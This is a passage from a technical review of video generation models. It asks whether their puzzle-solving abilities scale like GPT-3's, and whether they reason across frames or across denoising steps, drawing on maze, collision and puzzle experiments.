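Training on 50, 100 and 200 kinds of puzzle with the same number of clips would distinguish between these explanations. The successor suite from Xu and colleagues makes this more practical because it has 300 kinds of puzzle. Its scoring programs can also provide rewards for reinforcement learning, so a model could learn from its own attempts as well as from example videos.

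### The distance to GPT-3's scale

The largest cube run used less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, about as much as the smallest model in the GPT-3 family. That model solved almost no two-digit additions or symbol-removal puzzles, so if OpenAI had stopped at that scale, it would have missed most of what made GPT-3 notable. The comparison somewhat favors video, however, because the cube model used all its compute on a single task, while the smallest GPT-3 model learned from general text.

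Guo and colleagues tried to estimate how much compute near-perfect accuracy would take. They fitted the error of the best autoregressive models as

1 − a = A / C^α

where a is frame accuracy, C is training compute in PF-days, and A and α are constants. Using the third of the results with the most compute, they got an α of 1.06, which puts 98% accuracy at about 24 PF-days. Using the middle third, they got an α of 0.22, which puts it at about 420,000. To get 98% of whole videos right, the two estimates were about 250 PF-days and 10^14.

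The team presents these numbers only as illustrations, and they don't show whether a cube model trained with GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days would succeed. The model would easily get 98% of frames right by the first estimate, but would need more than a hundred times that compute by the second. The steeper recent trend supports the optimistic estimate, but accuracy often rises quickly for a while and then slows, as it did for the 120-million-parameter model.

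Kang's models were smaller still, with at most 456 million parameters. VBVR began with a much larger model but varied only the amount of fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about what more pretraining would do.

Large commercial models may also have abilities that these experiments couldn't reveal. Google DeepMind reports in *Video models are in-context learners* that Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 do better when given worked examples, with no change to their weights. On many vision and reasoning tasks, their error rates fell steadily as the number of examples grew. This is much stronger evidence of few-shot learning than the imitation experiments of 2024, and it reproduces one part of the GPT-3 pattern. In that pattern, larger models also benefit more from examples, but results for two separate products can't show this.

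## Whether a video model reasons frame by frame

Chain-of-thought prompting helps a language model because the model bases each new token on the steps it has already written. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model might use its frames in the same way. It could solve a maze, for example, by moving a circle a little further along the path in each frame. They called this "chain-of-frames" and saw early signs of it in the mazes and symmetry puzzles that Veo 3 sometimes solved.

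The hypothesis matters for the comparison with GPT-3 because gains from chain-of-thought were on the 2022 list of emergent abilities. A video counterpart that also appeared with scale would make the analogy much stronger. But a video that shows a solution in order doesn't prove that the model worked it out in order, since a bidirectional model may determine the end of a route before the middle.

### Several solutions in one unfinished video

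Wang and colleagues looked for the reasoning in unfinished videos. At each denoising step, they used the predicted velocity to calculate the model's current estimate of the finished video, then decoded that estimate into visible frames.

The model's early estimates often contained several solutions at once. A robot took both the upper and the lower route through a maze, a plant moved to four different shelves, and an L-shaped piece appeared at several overlaid angles. All but one of the alternatives faded over later steps. Wang's team inspected 200 examples by hand, from puzzles and real-world videos, and saw this pattern in 72% of them. In the rest, which were mostly simpler tasks, the model went straight to one solution. Sometimes an early estimate was wrong and later steps corrected it in every frame at once. The team concluded that video models reason mainly across denoising steps, not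 across frames, and called this "chain-of-steps".

The examples are good evidence that the answer forms across the whole video at once, but weaker evidence that the model compares alternatives and rejects the bad ones. The best prediction from a very noisy input is an average of possible videos, and an average of two routes shows both, so both could appear without any comparison. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no meaningful structure, whereas these candidates were sensible solutions. They also counted more candidates in a model fine-tuned on puzzles than in general video models. But an average of sensible solutions would look sensible too, and training on puzzles teaches a model which solutions are plausible. Xu and colleagues saw the same overlapping candidates in a model that generates text and still images, so the effect doesn't depend on video.

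### Adding noise to a step or to a frame

Wang's team also disrupted the process by replacing either the whole unfinished video with random noise at one denoising step, or a single frame with noise at every step. They used a version of Wan 2.2 fine-tuned on the VBVR puzzles, which normally scored 0.685. Replacing the whole video at one step cut the score to below 0.3, less than the 0.371 that Wan 2.2 scored without puzzle training. Replacing one frame at every step lowered the score much less.

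Comparing noise at one step with noise in one frame is uneven. Noise at one step erases everything the model has produced so far, so it has to start again with only the remaining steps. That would probably also ruin a video of a landscape, which requires no reasoning. Noise in one frame leaves all the others intact, and a bidirectional model can repair the gap from the frames on both sides, as Wang and colleagues point out. A fairer test would corrupt equal amounts of the video, or remove all the frames in which a decision happens, such as a turn at a junction.

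Two other results bear on how much the denoising steps contribute. In the first, the team averaged the activity of the model's middle layers across three random seeds, at the first step only. This raised the score from 0.685 to 0.716, so a change at the start can improve the final answer. But the gain was small, and averaging six seeds lowered the score to 0.675. In the second, a version of the model compressed to 4 steps instead of 50 still scored 0.605. Removing 92% of the steps should have done more harm if a solution required a long chain of them. Some of the loss may also be due to the researchers applying the puzzle training at half strength in this test.

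Nearly all the published examples come from models fine-tuned on puzzles, and all the video models generate their frames jointly. The findings therefore can't show how an autoregressive model works.

### Longer videos and longer mazes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Frames*, reported a result that seems to favour chain-of-frames. They fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 on 4,000 mazes of up to 6×6 cells, with routes of at most 12 moves. Every video had 81 frames. The model solved 96% of new mazes of the same kind and 80% of 8×8 mazes with routes of similar length. It solved only 32% to 44% of mazes with routes of 13 to 18 moves, depending on maze size.

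The researchers then generated longer videos without further training. Accuracy on larger mazes and longer routes rose steadily as the videos grew from 61 to 121 frames. At 141 frames, accuracy on the longer routes fell but was still higher than at 81. Li and colleagues blame the drop on the model's way of encoding frame positions, which works poorly far beyond the training length. They compare the gains to those of language models that do better when they write more before answering. In some long mazes, the character set off the wrong way, stopped and turned back, which it never did in the training videos.

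Part of the improvement may come from having enough frames to show the route. In 81 frames, a 12-move route gets about 6.8 frames per move, but an 18-move route gets only 4.5. With 121 frames, the 18-move route gets 6.7, close to the fastest pace in the training videos. Pace can't explain all of the improvement, because results also improved on larger mazes with shorter routes. But extra frames also add computation at every denoising step, whether or not the model works through the route frame by frame.

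More frames didn't help with tangrams, where the model had to slide seven shapes into an outline. Success depended largely on keeping the shapes intact, which is harder over a longer video.

These results are compatible with those of Wang's team. Both studies used versions of Wan 2.2, which can use extra frames as working space without filling them in order. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of length, with their model scoring 0.619 with 5 frames, 0.663 with 17 and 0.685 with the usual 100 or so. A version that dropped the intermediate frames after a few steps, leaving only the final picture, scored 0.581. Shorter videos may also score lower because they can't show every move. Even the character that turns back in the maze may be following a detour that the model determined all at once.

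### How early a model settles on a route

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, studied Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 without training them on puzzles. In their main mazes, an elf had to reach a gift without falling into a lake. They decoded the model's estimate at each step, as Wang's team had, and measured the movement in each cell of the maze. On 163 small mazes, the pattern of movement after 5 of Wan's 40 steps was already, on average, 93% similar to the final pattern. In larger mazes, the route took longer to settle.

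The route depended mostly on the random noise that the video started from. When the researchers added noise back partway through and let the model finish again, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25%. Routes from different starting noise differed by 68%.

Such early commitment seems to contradict the gradual elimination that Wang and colleagues described. Their model was most sensitive to noise at around steps 20 to 30 of 50, when it had nearly settled on an answer. But Newman's measure of similarity (the cosine between two maps of movement) can be high even when an early estimate shows a second route alongside the final one. If the second route were the same length, passed through different cells and had 40% as much movement, the similarity would still be 1/√(1 + 0.4²), or 93%. A model could therefore clearly favour one route by step 5 while fainter alternatives remain. The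 two studies also used different models and tasks.

The early estimates were good enough to predict which videos would succeed. With the computation needed for 10 complete videos, Newman and colleagues could start 73, stop each after 5 steps and finish only the best one. A program that knew the positions of the elf, the lakes and the gift ranked the candidates. On the smallest mazes, choosing the top two succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a random choice.

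Better selection wasn't enough for long routes. Wan 2.2 was reliable up to 9 moves but succeeded less than 10% of the time at 13 or more. Chaining clips together, using the last frame of one as the first frame of the next, raised success on routes of 10 to 13 moves from 16.4% with selection alone to 67.3%. On longer routes, success reached only 14.6%. Chaining is the nearest thing to chain-of-thought in these experiments with unmodified models, because each clip builds on the visible result of the one before. But it used up to three times as much computation, and the checking program selected which clips to continue.

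### Tasks in which each event changes the next

Mazes are a poor test of chain-of-frames because the whole maze is visible from the start and only the character's position changes. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) left mazes out of their main comparison because every method they tried solved more than 98% of them after training. Collisions are a better test, since each one changes what can happen later.

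In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models on videos of balls bouncing in a box. With five balls, the errors of bidirectional models grew as the videos got longer and contained more collisions, while those of autoregressive models stayed nearly flat. With a single ball, which only bounces off the walls, both kinds of model did equally well at every length. Using more than about 50 denoising steps did not consistently improve results. Adding layers helped more than widening them.

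The team also proved that denoising steps can't replace sequential ones when there is only one right answer. If the opening frames determine a single correct video x, an ideal network predicts the right velocity v at every noise level. The formula x = m − s·v, where m is the noisy video and s the proportion of noise, then gives the whole video after one step, and the later steps add nothing. If a chain of collisions is too long for the network to compute in one pass, more denoising steps therefore don't help. The proof assumes nearly perfect predictions, and applying it to collisions relies on a widely believed conjecture about which problems computers can solve in parallel. Real models make errors that later steps may repair, and many puzzles have several solutions. Even so, the result is a serious objection to treating denoising steps as equivalent to written reasoning.

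Generating frames in order seems to matter most in the early, noisy steps, which determine what happens in the video. *S2PD* (Hu, Olmeda Reino and Tewari, 2026) generates small blocks of video in order while the noise is high, then refines all the frames jointly. Its videos of chess games averaged 12.3 invalid transitions each, compared with 51.0 for a bidirectional model of the same size. When a model trained for both stages skipped the ordered one, the average was 52.1.

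Zhang's team compared these approaches on puzzles and on simulated robots that rearrange blocks. In FlowFree, the player connects matching coloured dots with paths that fill the board, and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows the percentage of videos that reached the goal using only legal moves. The 5-billion-parameter model is a fine-tuned Wan 2.2, and the team trained the 132-million-parameter model from scratch.

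| Task | Parameters | All frames jointly | In order, then jointly (S2PD) | Eight frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFree | 5B | 1.1 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 77.9 |
| Sokoban | 5B | 50.8 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| Six VBVR planning puzzles | 5B | 22.3 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 74.8 |
| Robot block planning | 5B | 42.6 | 62.9 | 73.9 | 70.1 |
| FlowFree | 132M | 0.0 | 41.2 | 5.8 | 58.6 |
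| Sokoban | 132M | 8.8 | 56.4 | 18.3 | 73.8 |

The models in the last two columns also learned when to stop, while the others had to fill a fixed length. Stopping can't explain most of the difference on FlowFree, because S2PD also had a fixed length and still reached 68.1%. Eight frames at a time worked best for the robots, probably because one movement of a block takes about that long.

Denoising also matters in these models, since concentrating training on high noise levels raised the larger model's FlowFree score from 46.8% to 77.9%. An autoregressive video model can therefore work through a puzzle in order, forming each move in the early denoising steps of that move's frames.

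### Whether frame-by-frame reasoning emerges with scale

Chain-of-thought counted as emergent because it helped large language models but not small ones. But generating frames in order helped a model with just 132 million parameters, after training on the game in question. The closer parallel in the 2022 catalogue is eight-digit addition, which a LaMDA model with 40 million parameters could do after fine-tuning on examples with the working written out.

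Commercial models show little of this ability without special training. In samples of 20 to 30 puzzles per benchmark, Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 solved no FlowFree boards and 5% of the Sokoban puzzles, even though Zhang and colleagues ignored minor errors in the models' videos. *OpenCoF* (2026) attributes existing generators' weakness partly to a lack of varied reasoning examples in ordinary training videos. Fine-tuning Wan 2.2 on a reasoning dataset covering 11 families of tasks improved the model's results on four benchmarks.

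Better answers from a video model don't necessarily mean better reasoning in its frames. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that, on the MME-CoF-Pro benchmark, answers can improve while the intermediate frames remain inconsistent or hallucinated.

A direct test for emergence would train small and large video models on the same data and compare how much each improves on unfamiliar puzzles when it generates more frames. If only the larger models improved, the result would match the chain-of-thought results from 2022. Li's team varied the number of frames but used a single model size, and Zhang's two models differed in design and pretraining as well as size.
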